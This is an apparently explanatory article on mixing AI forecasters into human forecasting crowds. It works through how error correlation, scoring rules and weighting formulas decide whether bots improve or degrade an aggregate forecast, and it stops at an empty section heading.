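# Does adding AI forecasters to human crowds reduce the diversity that makes aggregation work?

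## What AI forecasters are and how they enter human crowds

Forecast aggregation combines several forecasts of the same event into one. It works because people who judge separately tend to make different mistakes, and averaging partly cancels them. Until recently, every member of such a crowd was a person. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now estimate the probability of election results, wars and interest-rate decisions about as well as skilled people can, so anyone who runs a forecasting panel has to decide whether and how to use them.

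Suppose a panel holds 50 human forecasts on whether a ceasefire will last until March, and its organiser can add 200 AI forecasts at almost no cost. By comparison, the blogger Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters (people with the best records in earlier forecasting research) costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Whether the organiser should add the AI forecasts depends on how they go wrong. If they are wrong on different questions from the human forecasts, the panel of 250 should beat the panel of 50. If all 200 are wrong together, the hybrid aggregate (the single forecast computed from both human and AI forecasts) will be little more than the output of one AI system, because the AI forecasts outnumber the human ones four to one.

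### Questions, tournaments and crowd forecasts

A forecasting question asks about a future event in terms specific enough to leave little room for dispute later. Metaculus, an online platform where thousands of people post probabilities, rejects "When will the United States collapse?" as ambiguous and prefers the form "Will X happen by date Y?", with written criteria for settling the answer. A forecasting tournament scores every participant on a set of such questions and often has a prize pool. The set matters because one question provides little evidence of skill. Events that a good forecaster puts at 90% should still fail to happen one time in ten.

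An organiser combines individual forecasts into a single crowd forecast, usually by taking their mean or their median, which is the middle forecast. In an example from Metaculus, three forecasters give 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60% and the mean is about 53%. If the lowest forecast drops to 2%, the median stays at 60% but the mean falls to about 47%. A few extreme forecasts therefore have little effect on Metaculus's community prediction, which is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.

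The median gives less protection against a bloc. Under headcount weighting, every forecaster, human or AI, has the same weight. If 50 people average 40% and 200 AI forecasts average 60%, the mean of all 250 is 56%. The median lies between the 125th and 126th forecasts in order of size. If every person forecasts lower than every AI, the median falls between the 75th and 76th AI forecasts, and if every person forecasts higher, it falls between the 125th and 126th. The median therefore stays near the middle of the AI forecasts whatever the 50 people predict.

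### Scoring rules

Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule gives each forecast a numerical score. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are the common choices for event probabilities, according to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026).

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Some studies add the squared differences for both outcomes, which doubles these scores, so Brier scores from different studies are not always directly comparable.

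The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. An 80% forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 after a yes and ln 0.2 = −1.61 after a no, and scores closer to zero are better. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if right and loses 2.3 if wrong. Metaculus compares forecasters by the difference between their log scores, times 100. On that scale, a team at 80% beats a team at 60% by about 29 points when the event happens, and a head-to-head score of 0 means equal accuracy.

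Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A rule that scored forecasters by the probability they gave the correct answer would not be proper. Metaculus illustrates this with a fair die. Someone who believes that a six has a 17% chance would score 0.72 on average by reporting 17%, but 0.80 by reporting 5%.

The three forecasters at 80%, 60% and 20% also show why averaging helps. If the event happens, their Brier scores average 0.28, while their mean forecast of 53% scores better, at 0.22. If it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.35 and the mean forecast scores 0.28. Under the Brier score, a mean forecast never does worse than the individual forecasters do on average, though it can do worse than the best of them. The size of the gain depends on how much their errors offset one another.

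### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster, or bot, is a language model that gives probabilities for future events, usually with search and a fixed procedure around it. The simplest bot takes a question and outputs a probability. It has no information later than its training data, so most builders add a program that searches for recent articles on the question and puts them into the prompt, together with the resolution criteria and instructions on how to reason. In the more elaborate designs that Xu and colleagues describe, the model selects each action, such as another search or a calculation, until it outputs a probability.

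The same model with the same prompt gives a somewhat different probability on each run, because it generates text partly at random. Developers therefore average several samples, often from different companies' models. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) describes one such system, built by the firm Cassi AI. The system writes sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current material, and filters it for relevance and recency. Several models then produce forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and gives the final probability.

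Builders call everything around the model "scaffolding". In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Alexander used an estimate that good scaffolding was equivalent to about nine months of progress in the underlying models, but warned that the estimate was about nine months old. By November, Alexander put the lead of specialised systems at about six months.

The panel's 200 AI forecasts might come from 200 runs of one bot, or from 200 builders who mostly use the same few models and search the same news. Averaging repeated runs reduces random error, but not the errors the model makes every time.

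### How accurate AI forecasters are in late 2026

Most claims that AI forecasters match people refer to ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half its questions are dataset questions, which software generates from time series such as share prices and conflict records. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5.

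In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had likely matched superforecasters. Its tests found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and Cassi's system (p = 0.41), two systems from xAI (p = 0.16 and 0.15) or one from Google DeepMind (p = 0.14). Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Failing to find a difference is weaker than showing that accuracy is equal, particularly with p-values near 0.15, and the institute itself interprets the results as parity rather than AI superiority.

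By October, superforecasters and the best specialised AI forecasters were nearly tied at the top of the table, with index scores of 68.9 and 68.8, ahead of ordinary people at 62.8 and language models without special tuning at a little over 61 (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis of the benchmark's data, gives the index as 100 × (1 − √B), where B is a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. Answering 50% to every question scores 50, perfect foresight scores 100, and 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097.

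The main dissent is *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services and so has a commercial interest in the answer. The article objects that the human scores date from July 2024 and come from people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise in teams. It also objects that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about looking up data. Good Judgment's earlier piece, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, relays the worry that with several AI systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human mark by luck. Good Judgment's complaint about the old baseline is sound. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its comparison rests on an extrapolation that grows less reliable with time, and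 it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

Metaculus tournaments avoid the problem of a stale human baseline because professionals and bots answer the same new questions. In summer 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who wrote a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, now considers them close, though he also works with the AI forecasting company Preseen. AI forecasters seem nearly as accurate as professionals on the kind of questions these contests use. That doesn't settle whether an organiser should add them to a human crowd, because two equally accurate forecasters may miss on the same questions or on different ones.

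### Spread and error diversity

Error correlation is the degree to which two forecasters miss on the same questions in the same direction. A crowd has error diversity when its members' errors are weakly correlated, and this diversity makes averaging their forecasts useful. Metaculus includes this condition when it explains the wisdom of crowds, saying that individual biases balance out "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way".

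Spread, or how far apart the forecasts on one question are, is a different quantity. Suppose the best possible forecast from public information is 50% on each of two questions. Ann and Ben answer 60% and 80% on the first, then 20% and 40% on the second, so their averages, 70% and 30%, are each 20 points off. Cara and Dev answer 40% and 60%, then 60% and 40%, so their average is 50% both times. Both pairs have a spread of 20 points on each question, but averaging doesn't cancel Ann and Ben's errors because they err in the same direction.

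The spread of forecasts can be a misleading measure of error diversity. Organisers may be tempted to use it, especially with bots, because they can see the spread as soon as the forecasts arrive but can measure error diversity only after many questions have resolved. Raising the randomness of a model's output, or telling each run to play a different character, will widen the spread without adding any information about the world. Fifty people who each researched a question separately may give forecasts within five percentage points of one another, and their small errors can still cancel. Among forecasters of a given accuracy, wider disagreement does go with a better average, but nobody knows the accuracy in advance either.

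### Three routes into a crowd

AI can make the errors within a crowd more correlated, an effect called homogenization. It can do this as an extra member, as an adviser to the human members, or as a reader of their forecasts.

In a panel, bots can take part as members, submitting probabilities that the organiser averages with everyone else's. As of October 2025, Metaculus left bots out of its aggregates by default. Elsewhere, human and AI forecasts are published separately, and readers decide whether and how to combine them. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, lists the Metaculus community's probabilities beside those of three AI forecasters, from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. For six events it also gives the median of an expert survey. Someone who simply averaged the five figures for one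 of those events would give AI three fifths of the weight. That would make the errors less diverse if bots resemble one another more than people do. There is reason to expect that they do, since many bots share base models, training data and news sources.

AI can also influence a crowd of 50 people without being added as a member. De Neufville reports that top human forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their own analysis. Suppose all 50 people consult the same model and each moves halfway towards its answer. If that answer is 20 points too high, the crowd forecast will be 10 points too high even if the people's own errors cancel perfectly, and a crowd of 5,000 would have the same error. Metaculus guards against a similar problem among its members by hiding the community prediction when a question opens, so that early forecasts do not anchor later ones. Many of its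 tournaments extend the hidden period to stop people from copying the crowd. An organiser has no such control over a chatbot and cannot see its influence from the membership list. But a chatbot may also supply facts that people would have missed, and people who ask it different questions may get different answers, so the net effect has to be tested by experiment.

A bot may also see the human forecasts that the organiser later averages with its own. On market questions, ForecastBench's prompt includes the platform's price from ten days before the forecast is due. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Dominus compared the benchmark's own baseline models, which have no search tools, with and without the price. Without it they scored 51.5 on the index, where answering 50% to every question scores 50. With it they scored 68.1,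 but submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters also saw the prices, so including them does not by itself favour AI, but nearly all the skill of those baseline models on market questions came from the humans who set the price.

Search can produce the same dependence unintentionally. In a Financial Times test on Federal Reserve rate decisions, summarised by Good Judgment, the AI system only matched the market. A market tracker and the prediction market Polymarket appeared as anchors in its written rationales.

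Averaging the crowd's forecast with that of a bot that draws on it counts the crowd twice. If four fifths of the bot's forecast is the crowd's figure and one fifth is its own analysis, an equal average of crowd and bot is nine tenths crowd. Almost all of the crowd's error remains, while the close agreement between the two forecasts looks like independent confirmation. An organiser who wants a second opinion has to keep the crowd's figure out of both the bot's prompt and its search results. Otherwise, it makes sense to treat the bot's forecast as a revision of the crowd's and test whether it does better than the original.

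## Why error correlation decides whether another forecaster helps

Even forecasters who never see one another's numbers share some error, because they read the same news and hold the same mistaken assumptions. Statisticians worked out how much shared error harms an average long before AI forecasters existed, and an organiser can use their results to test whether bots will improve a panel. The test requires the error of the human average, the error of the AI average, and the correlation between those two errors.

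### The ambiguity decomposition

Suppose k forecasters give probabilities f₁ to fₖ for one event. Call their mean m and the outcome y, which is 1 or 0. Each forecaster's error is the distance from the forecast to the mean plus the distance from the mean to the outcome:

fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − m) + (m − y)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (fᵢ − m)² + (m − y)² + 2(fᵢ − m)(m − y). The product term averages to zero across the forecasters, because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives:

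(m − y)² = mean of (fᵢ − y)² − mean of (fᵢ − m)²

The squared error of the average forecast therefore equals the members' mean squared error minus their spread (the variance of the forecasts around their mean). If the event happens, the three forecasters at 80%, 60% and 20% have a mean squared error of 0.280 and a spread of 0.062, so the squared error of their average is 0.218.

This identity is called the ambiguity decomposition. Krogh and Vedelsby derived it for groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, where they called the spread "ambiguity". Their version allows unequal weights, as long as they sum to one. They introduced it by remarking that a million identical networks carry no more information than one. Writers on human crowds call the same identity Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem.

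### Why a wider spread does not make a better crowd

Making the forecasts more varied does not necessarily reduce the crowd's error, even though the identity subtracts spread from the members' mean squared error. Suppose the forecaster at 80% moves to 100% and the one at 20% moves to 0%. The mean stays at 53%, so the crowd's error stays at 0.218. The spread rises from 0.062 to 0.169, but the members' mean squared error rises by the same amount, from 0.280 to 0.387.

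Krogh and Vedelsby wrote "We want the networks to disagree!", but on the condition that individual errors don't increase. That condition is hard to meet. They trained five networks on different subsets of 200 examples, which made the networks disagree more but also gave each one less to learn from. The group's error was the same whether they held back 40 examples from each network or none, and in other set-ups, holding back examples sometimes reduced the error and sometimes increased it. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes the general objection that changing the spread usually changes the individual errors as well, so the identity alone doesn't determine the net effect.

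Data on economists support the same conclusion. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which US economists have given quarterly forecasts since 1968. They compared the spread of nominal GDP forecasts with the error of the average forecast, using about 200 quarters for each forecast horizon. The error tended to be larger when the spread was wider. The rank correlation was 0.31 for the current quarter, 0.25 for two quarters ahead and 0.14 for four quarters ahead.

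These correlations don't show that disagreement does harm, because a quarter that is hard to forecast produces both wide disagreement and large errors. When Reia and Fontanari replaced the economists with simulated forecasters whose errors were unbiased and independent, the correlations were even higher, at 0.37 to 0.44. A wide spread of forecasts is therefore better evidence that the question is hard than that the crowd is good.

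Among equally accurate forecasters, a wider spread means weaker error correlation. If each has error variance σ² and any two have error correlation ρ, the expected spread of k forecasts is σ²(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/k). When accuracy also varies, a wider spread can come from either independent judgment or noise.

For this reason, Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, defines diversity as weak correlation between errors and relies on measurements instead of the identity. Douven fitted a logistic regression to the forecasts of 15 language models to estimate a weight for each model. The size of a model's weight had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the independence of its errors and −0.08 with its accuracy rank. With only 15 models, the first correlation falls just short of conventional statistical significance, so the evidence is suggestive.

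### How soon a correlated crowd stops improving

This example uses invented numbers for a panel of 50 people and an unlimited supply of bots. Errors are scaled so that each person's error variance is 1, and any two people have an error correlation of 0.2. Each bot is more accurate, with an error variance of 0.6, but any two bots have an error correlation of 0.8.

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances in it. For k forecasters that means k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

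(σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k

As k grows, (1 − ρ)σ²/k shrinks towards zero, but ρσ² doesn't change. The total error therefore can't fall below ρσ², the part that all members share.

The average of the 50 people has error variance 0.2 + 0.8/50 = 0.216. Doubling the panel to 100 would reduce this only to 0.208, and adding more similar people could never get it below 0.2. The corresponding limit for the bots is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Fifty bots reach 0.482 and 200 reach 0.481, so the extra 150 add almost nothing. The average of just three people has error variance 0.467, which is lower than any number of these bots can reach, even though each bot is much more accurate than each person.

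In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) proved that the formula still holds on average when some pairs of forecasters have more in common than others, as they do in real crowds. With the mean variance in place of σ² and the mean covariance in place of ρσ², it gives the average performance of all groups of size k within a given pool. They applied it to the same survey of economists and estimated error correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. At the shortest of their four forecast horizons, averaging five growth forecasts reduced the mean squared error by 16%, and averaging 15 reduced it by 18%. For inflation the reductions were 34% and 39%. They concluded that 5 to 10 representative forecasters capture most of the benefit.

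The word "representative" matters because their result applies to adding forecasters of the kind already in the pool. Adding a different kind of forecaster changes the mean covariance and so can lower the floor.

The floor depends on the covariance of the bots' errors, not on their correlation alone, so an organiser can't lower it by adding independent random noise to each bot's forecast. Suppose the noise doubles each bot's error variance from 0.6 to 1.2. The correlation between two bots' errors falls from 0.8 to 0.4, but their covariance stays at 0.48, so the floor doesn't change. The error variance of the 50-bot average rises slightly, from 0.482 to 0.494.

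### The effective number of forecasters

Dividing the error variance of one forecaster by that of the average gives the number of independent forecasters who would do equally well:

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The 50 people amount to 4.6 independent people, while the 50 bots amount to 1.24 independent bots and 200 bots to 1.25. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ however large the crowd is, so the limit is 5 for these people and 1.25 for these bots.

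The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). They studied how much a decision maker learns from several sources whose errors are related, mainly when those errors are jointly normal. They found that the upper limits on precision were "remarkably low" and that the value of each further source can fall rapidly. Morrison and Schmittlein, in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (1991), explained the result geometrically and described what one more correlated expert adds as "usually very little".

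The best person to add may therefore not be the most accurate one available. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu recount a 1978 result by the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who modelled how well the mean of a group of experts tracks the truth. In his model, adding experts who lowered the group's average correlation helped more than adding those with the best individual records.

Broomell and Budescu also modelled where the correlation comes from. In their model, each expert takes a weighted average of the available cues, such as medical tests or past sales, and adds some random error. Experts become more alike when they weight the cues similarly and when the cues are correlated with one another, and the correlation between cues plays the central role. By that account, bots that use similar models to read the same search results should make very similar forecasts. The published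 correlations they list for human experts are also high, at 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. But these figures cannot go straight into the formula for the effective number, because they are correlations between judgments rather than errors, and two good forecasters agree partly because both are right.

### Combining a human average with an AI average

A panel with both people and bots has at least two levels of correlation within it, and a third between the groups. The simplest way to handle this is to average each group separately and then combine the two averages. Let H be the error variance of the human average, A that of the AI average, and C the covariance between their errors. If the AI average gets weight w and the human average gets 1 − w, the error variance of the hybrid aggregate is:

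V(w) = (1 − w)²H + w²A + 2w(1 − w)C

Multiplying out and collecting the powers of w gives a more useful form:

V(w) = H − 2w(H − C) + w²(H + A − 2C)

When w is very small, the w² term is negligible. A small AI weight therefore reduces the error exactly when C, the covariance between the AI and human averages' errors, is below H, the variance of the human average's error. This condition does not depend on A, so even an inaccurate AI average can help a little if its errors differ enough from the human average's, although its best weight will be small.

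Setting the derivative of V(w) to zero gives the best AI weight:

w* = (H − C) / (H + A − 2C)

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, traces this method of weighting two forecasts to Bates and Granger in 1969. The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two errors, so it is positive unless the groups make identical mistakes. At the best weight, the error variance is H − (H − C)²/(H + A − 2C). Because V(w) is a parabola, it returns to H at twice the best weight, and any larger AI weight makes the hybrid worse than the humans alone.

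Suppose the error covariance between any person and any bot in the example is 0.1. Averaging within each group doesn't change this covariance, so C is also 0.1. With H = 0.216 and A = 0.482 for 50 bots, the best AI weight is 0.116/0.498, or about 23%, and the break-even weight is about 47%. The table shows how the same bots affect the panel under different weights. Under headcount weighting, 50 bots have half the total weight and 200 bots have four fifths.

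| Panel | Members' mean squared error | Expected spread | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people | 1.000 | 0.784 | 0.216 |
| 50 people and 50 bots, headcount weighting | 0.800 | 0.575 | 0.225 |
| 50 people and 200 bots, headcount weighting | 0.680 | 0.332 | 0.348 |
| 50 people and 50 bots, bots' total weight 23% | 0.908 | 0.719 | 0.189 |

The first two columns of figures are the terms of the ambiguity decomposition, and subtracting the second from the first gives the third. Adding 200 bots at headcount weighting lowers the average member's error from 1.000 to 0.680, but it reduces the spread by more, so the panel's forecast gets worse. The panel's accuracy falls from the equivalent of 4.6 independent people to 2.9, although every bot is more accurate than every existing member.

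Giving 50 of the same bots a total weight of 23% reduces the error variance by an eighth, to 0.189. That is below the floor of 0.2 for people alone, so no number of additional people like these could reduce it as far. The same AI forecasts can therefore improve or damage a panel, depending on their weight.

An organiser who wants to keep headcount weighting could get nearly the same result by limiting the number of bots. In the example, adding 15 bots to the 50 people gives an error variance of 0.189. The panel beats the people alone with up to 43 bots, and does worse than them with 44. Most of the benefit comes from the first bot, which at a weight of 19% lowers the error variance to 0.194, about four fifths of the improvement available from 50 bots.

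The gain is sensitive to C. If the covariance between people and bots were 0.15 instead of 0.1, the best AI weight would fall to 17% and the error variance would be 0.205. At 0.2, the best weight would be 5% and the bots would be hardly worth including. At 0.216 or above, no positive AI weight helps. Anything that makes the human forecasts more like the bots', such as panel members consulting the same models, can therefore eliminate the benefit before the organiser adds any bots.

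When C exceeds H, the formula gives the AI average a negative weight, which moves the forecast away from that average. Krogh and Vedelsby ruled out negative weights and noted that a member can be so inaccurate, or so correlated with the rest, that its best weight is zero. Douven's regression allowed negative weights and gave them to nine of the 15 models.

The formula also covers a bot whose forecast is four fifths the crowd's and one fifth its own analysis. If the error in that analysis is independent and has variance 0.6, A is 0.162 and C is 0.173. The best AI weight is then 132%, and the weight on the human average is negative, because the bot's forecast already includes too much of the crowd's. If weights must stay between 0 and 100%, the organiser does best to use the bot's forecast alone.

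### Why a bot's best weight depends on the company it keeps

How much weight a bot should get depends on who else is on the panel. If one of the 50 people were paired with one bot, H would be 1, A would be 0.6, and the best weight for the bot would be 64%. With 50 people and 50 bots, the best weight for all the bots together is only 23%, because averaging removes most of the people's error but little of the bots'.

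*Optimal Forecasting Groups* generalizes this result to crowds made up of distinct types, whose members are equally accurate and have more covariance with one another than with outsiders. The most accurate type should be in the majority in a small group, but in a large group the type with the least covariance among its own members should dominate. Comparing the accuracy of one bot and one person is therefore a poor guide to choosing a panel of 50.

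The same principle applies within a team of bots. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, had five models forecast 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament and tried every allowed way of dividing five forecasts among them. The best team included four models. They then removed each member in turn and found the best team without it. Removing Grok 4, only the third most accurate model by itself, lowered the best score by about 1.7 points on a scale where 50% forecasts earn 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other.

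Aitchison and colleagues attribute Grok 4's value to its low correlation with the other models. They directly measured how far its probabilities differed from those of the other models, which is closer to measuring spread than error correlation. The loss of accuracy when Grok 4 was removed is better evidence that its errors were complementary. However, they give no confidence intervals, and with 113 questions the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

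### What the calculation assumes

The derivation assumes that errors are unbiased, meaning that they average to zero over many questions. Real forecasters may be biased, and averaging does not remove a bias that they all share. The two-group formulas still hold if H and A are mean squared errors and C is the mean product of the two groups' errors. Bias can then help a hybrid, because a group that tends to forecast too high partly offsets one that tends to forecast too low. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* allows for biased members and finds that in large groups accuracy and diversity trade off linearly.

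It is hard to tell how common bias is. In 85% of 8,650 sets of forecasts, the average was further from the truth than it should have been with unbiased forecasters, so Reia and Fontanari concluded that the economists were biased. But their test assumed independent errors, so unbiased economists who all missed the same surprise would fail it too.

If the best possible forecast on a yes-or-no question is 70%, even a perfect forecaster misses the outcome by 0.3 or 0.7. Every forecaster shares this unavoidable error, so calculating errors from outcomes adds the same amount to H, A and C, provided that forecasters' own mistakes are unrelated to the luck of the outcome. That amount cancels in H − C and in H + A − 2C, so the best weight doesn't change.

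The unavoidable part does raise measured correlations. If it has variance 1 on the example's scale, the error correlation between two people rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and that between two bots from 0.8 to 0.925. The effective number of the 50 people drops from 4.6 to 1.6, although their forecasts are as good as before. A high error correlation calculated from outcomes is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that forecasters think alike, and comparing one group's correlation with another's is more informative.

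The formulas also require the organiser to know H, A and C. Schmittlein, Kim and Morrison point out that the theoretically best weights are best only if the true variances and covariances are known, but in practice organisers have to estimate these from past forecasts. According to *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026), estimated weights often do worse than a plain average because errors in the weights add to the error of the combined forecast. The example leaves some room for such errors, since any AI weight between 10% and 35% keeps the error variance below 0.2. The 80% weight that headcount weighting gives 200 bots is far outside that range.

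Finally, the calculation assumes that everyone forecasts on one scale and that the organiser takes a weighted mean on it. Averaging probabilities can lose information. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds and each reaches 70% using separate evidence. Their mean is 70%, but someone who had both pieces of evidence would say 84%. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves that, in general, the arithmetic mean of well-calibrated forecasts is under-confident. Extremizing, which pushes the averaged probability towards 0 or 1, can correct for this, but the right amount depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If two runs of one bot both return 70% after reading the same articles, there is no reason to go above 70%.

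## How similar the errors of AI forecasters are

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three language models from different companies, and described the models as "a single oracle with noise". These correlations aren't comparable with the invented figure of 0.8 for the bots in the worked example, because they include the effect of chance in how events turned out, which every forecaster shares, and the example's figure does not.

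### Three models on 568 Metaculus questions

Spiro found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77 across 568 yes-or-no questions. The questions had resolved on Metaculus between January 2019 and December 2025, and each had at least 20 human forecasters. Each model received the title and background of every question and returned one probability. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a forecast of 70% has an error of −0.3 if the answer is yes and +0.7 if it is no. The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini.

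| Forecaster | Brier score, all 568 questions | Brier score, 414 questions without likely leaks | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.183 | 0.242 | +0.118 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.161 | 0.212 | +0.071 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.182 | 0.248 | +0.140 |
| Metaculus community | 0.084 | 0.100 | – |

All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and were much less accurate than the human crowd. Part of that gap arose because the models had no search tools, whereas people could follow the news while a question was open. The models are also old. The best AI forecasters of late 2026 combine much stronger models with search, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurate they are. The correlations may also overstate how similar current bots' errors are, because all three models lacked the same late news.

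The models may also have read about some of the outcomes in their training data. Spiro flagged 154 questions as likely leaks because all three models had given the correct answer a probability above 95%. Without those questions the average correlation was 0.78, so leaks of that kind don't explain the result. This check is rough because it discards questions that were simply easy and keeps those whose outcome only one or two models had seen. Douven used a stricter test, keeping only questions that resolved after the training data of all 15 models ended. The average forecast of five small models had a Brier score 36% worse than that of ten large commercial models on the full set of questions, but 9% worse on the questions that passed this test, so memory can considerably distort comparisons between models.

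### What the outcome adds to the correlation

Suppose an event has a true probability of 50%, and two forecasters each report 50% plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The outcome is either 0 or 1, so it always differs from the true probability by 0.5, which adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the variance of each forecaster's error. The noise adds another 0.1² = 0.01. Both forecasters face the same outcome, so the covariance of their errors is 0.25 and the correlation is 0.25/0.26 ≈ 0.96, even though they have no mistakes in common.

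For a true probability q and independent noise with standard deviation s, the correlation is:

q(1 − q) / [q(1 − q) + s²]

If the noise in the example rises to 30 points, the correlation falls to 0.74. The less accurate pair looks more diverse, although the two forecasters in each pair share no mistakes. A high raw correlation on yes-or-no questions can therefore be a sign of accuracy.

This undermines Spiro's comparison with people, whose error correlations Spiro puts at 0.1 to 0.3. Those figures come from Mannes, Soll and Larrick's 2014 paper on select crowds, not from the people who answered the 568 questions. They are also implausibly low for yes-or-no events. If an event has probability q, its outcome has a variance of q(1 − q). The noise in an unbiased forecast can have at most the same variance, which happens when the forecast is always either 0% or 100%. At least half of each forecaster's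 error variance therefore comes from the shared outcome, so unbiased forecasters with independent noise can't have an error correlation below 0.5. The human range probably reflects a different kind of task or a different measure. A fair comparison would need human correlations calculated in the same way on the same questions.

Spiro also puts the effective number of forecasters among the three models at about 1.3, but the standard formula gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18. Spiro's figure matches 1/0.77, the limit for an unlimited number of such models. The correction makes the models look even more alike, but neither figure is a count of independent opinions, since the same formula gives 1.02 for the two forecasters with independent noise.

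Spiro's figures allow a rough correction for luck. After subtracting the squared bias from each Brier score, the models' average error variance is 0.163 and the average covariance between two of them is 0.125, a correlation of 0.77. If the Metaculus community forecast as well as anyone could have, its Brier score of 0.084 was entirely luck. Subtracting 0.084 from both the variance and the covariance leaves 0.079 and 0.041, a correlation of about 0.5. If the community made avoidable errors too, there was less luck to subtract, and the correlation lies between 0.5 and 0.77. The models therefore seem to share substantial error that luck doesn't explain. This calculation assumes that the models knew nothing the community didn't, which would be false if outcomes had leaked to them. It also counts late news that all three models lacked as a shared mistake.

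### Measures that separate shared mistakes from luck

A more direct version of this correction subtracts a strong benchmark forecast from each forecast, question by question, and correlates what remains. In the example, subtracting the true 50% would leave only the independent noise, with a correlation of zero. Real benchmarks have errors too, and subtracting one adds the same error to every forecaster's remainder. If the benchmark has independent noise of 5 points and the forecasters have 10, the measured correlation will be 0.2 instead of zero, and if both have 10, it will be 0.5. The benchmark therefore has to be much more accurate than the forecasters. It also has to date from the same moment and exclude their forecasts.

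Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a similar method on job applications. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then subtracted a human rating from each model's rating. The correlation between models in these differences was typically about 0.65. Human ratings of job fit are subjective, so some of that correlation may come from the human raters' errors.

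Another option is to compare pairs of people, pairs of bots, and mixed pairs on the same questions at the same time. The effect of the shared outcome cancels out when one covariance is subtracted from another, but not when correlations are subtracted. Suppose people have independent noise of 20 points and bots have 10, again on events with even odds. The error covariance is 0.25 for every pair, which is correct because no group shares more mistakes than another. Yet the correlation is 0.86 between two people and 0.96 between two bots. An organiser also needs covariances to decide how much weight to give the AI forecasts.

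Correlating squared errors, as Douven did, solves the problem only for events with even odds. If two forecasters' estimates have independent noise of 10 percentage points, their squared errors have a correlation of zero when the true probability is 50%, but about 0.90 when it is 80%.

An organiser who can't wait for outcomes can measure the divergence between forecasts. Aitchison and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two probability distributions with their average, and found that most leading models' forecasts were close together. This measure gives more weight to gaps near certainty, so the gap between 79% and 99% counts about two and a half times as much as the gap between 60% and 80%. A divergence close to zero is good evidence of redundancy, because nearly identical forecasts must have nearly identical errors. A large divergence is harder to interpret,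 since it shows only how far apart the forecasts are.

### Splitting errors into bias, information and noise

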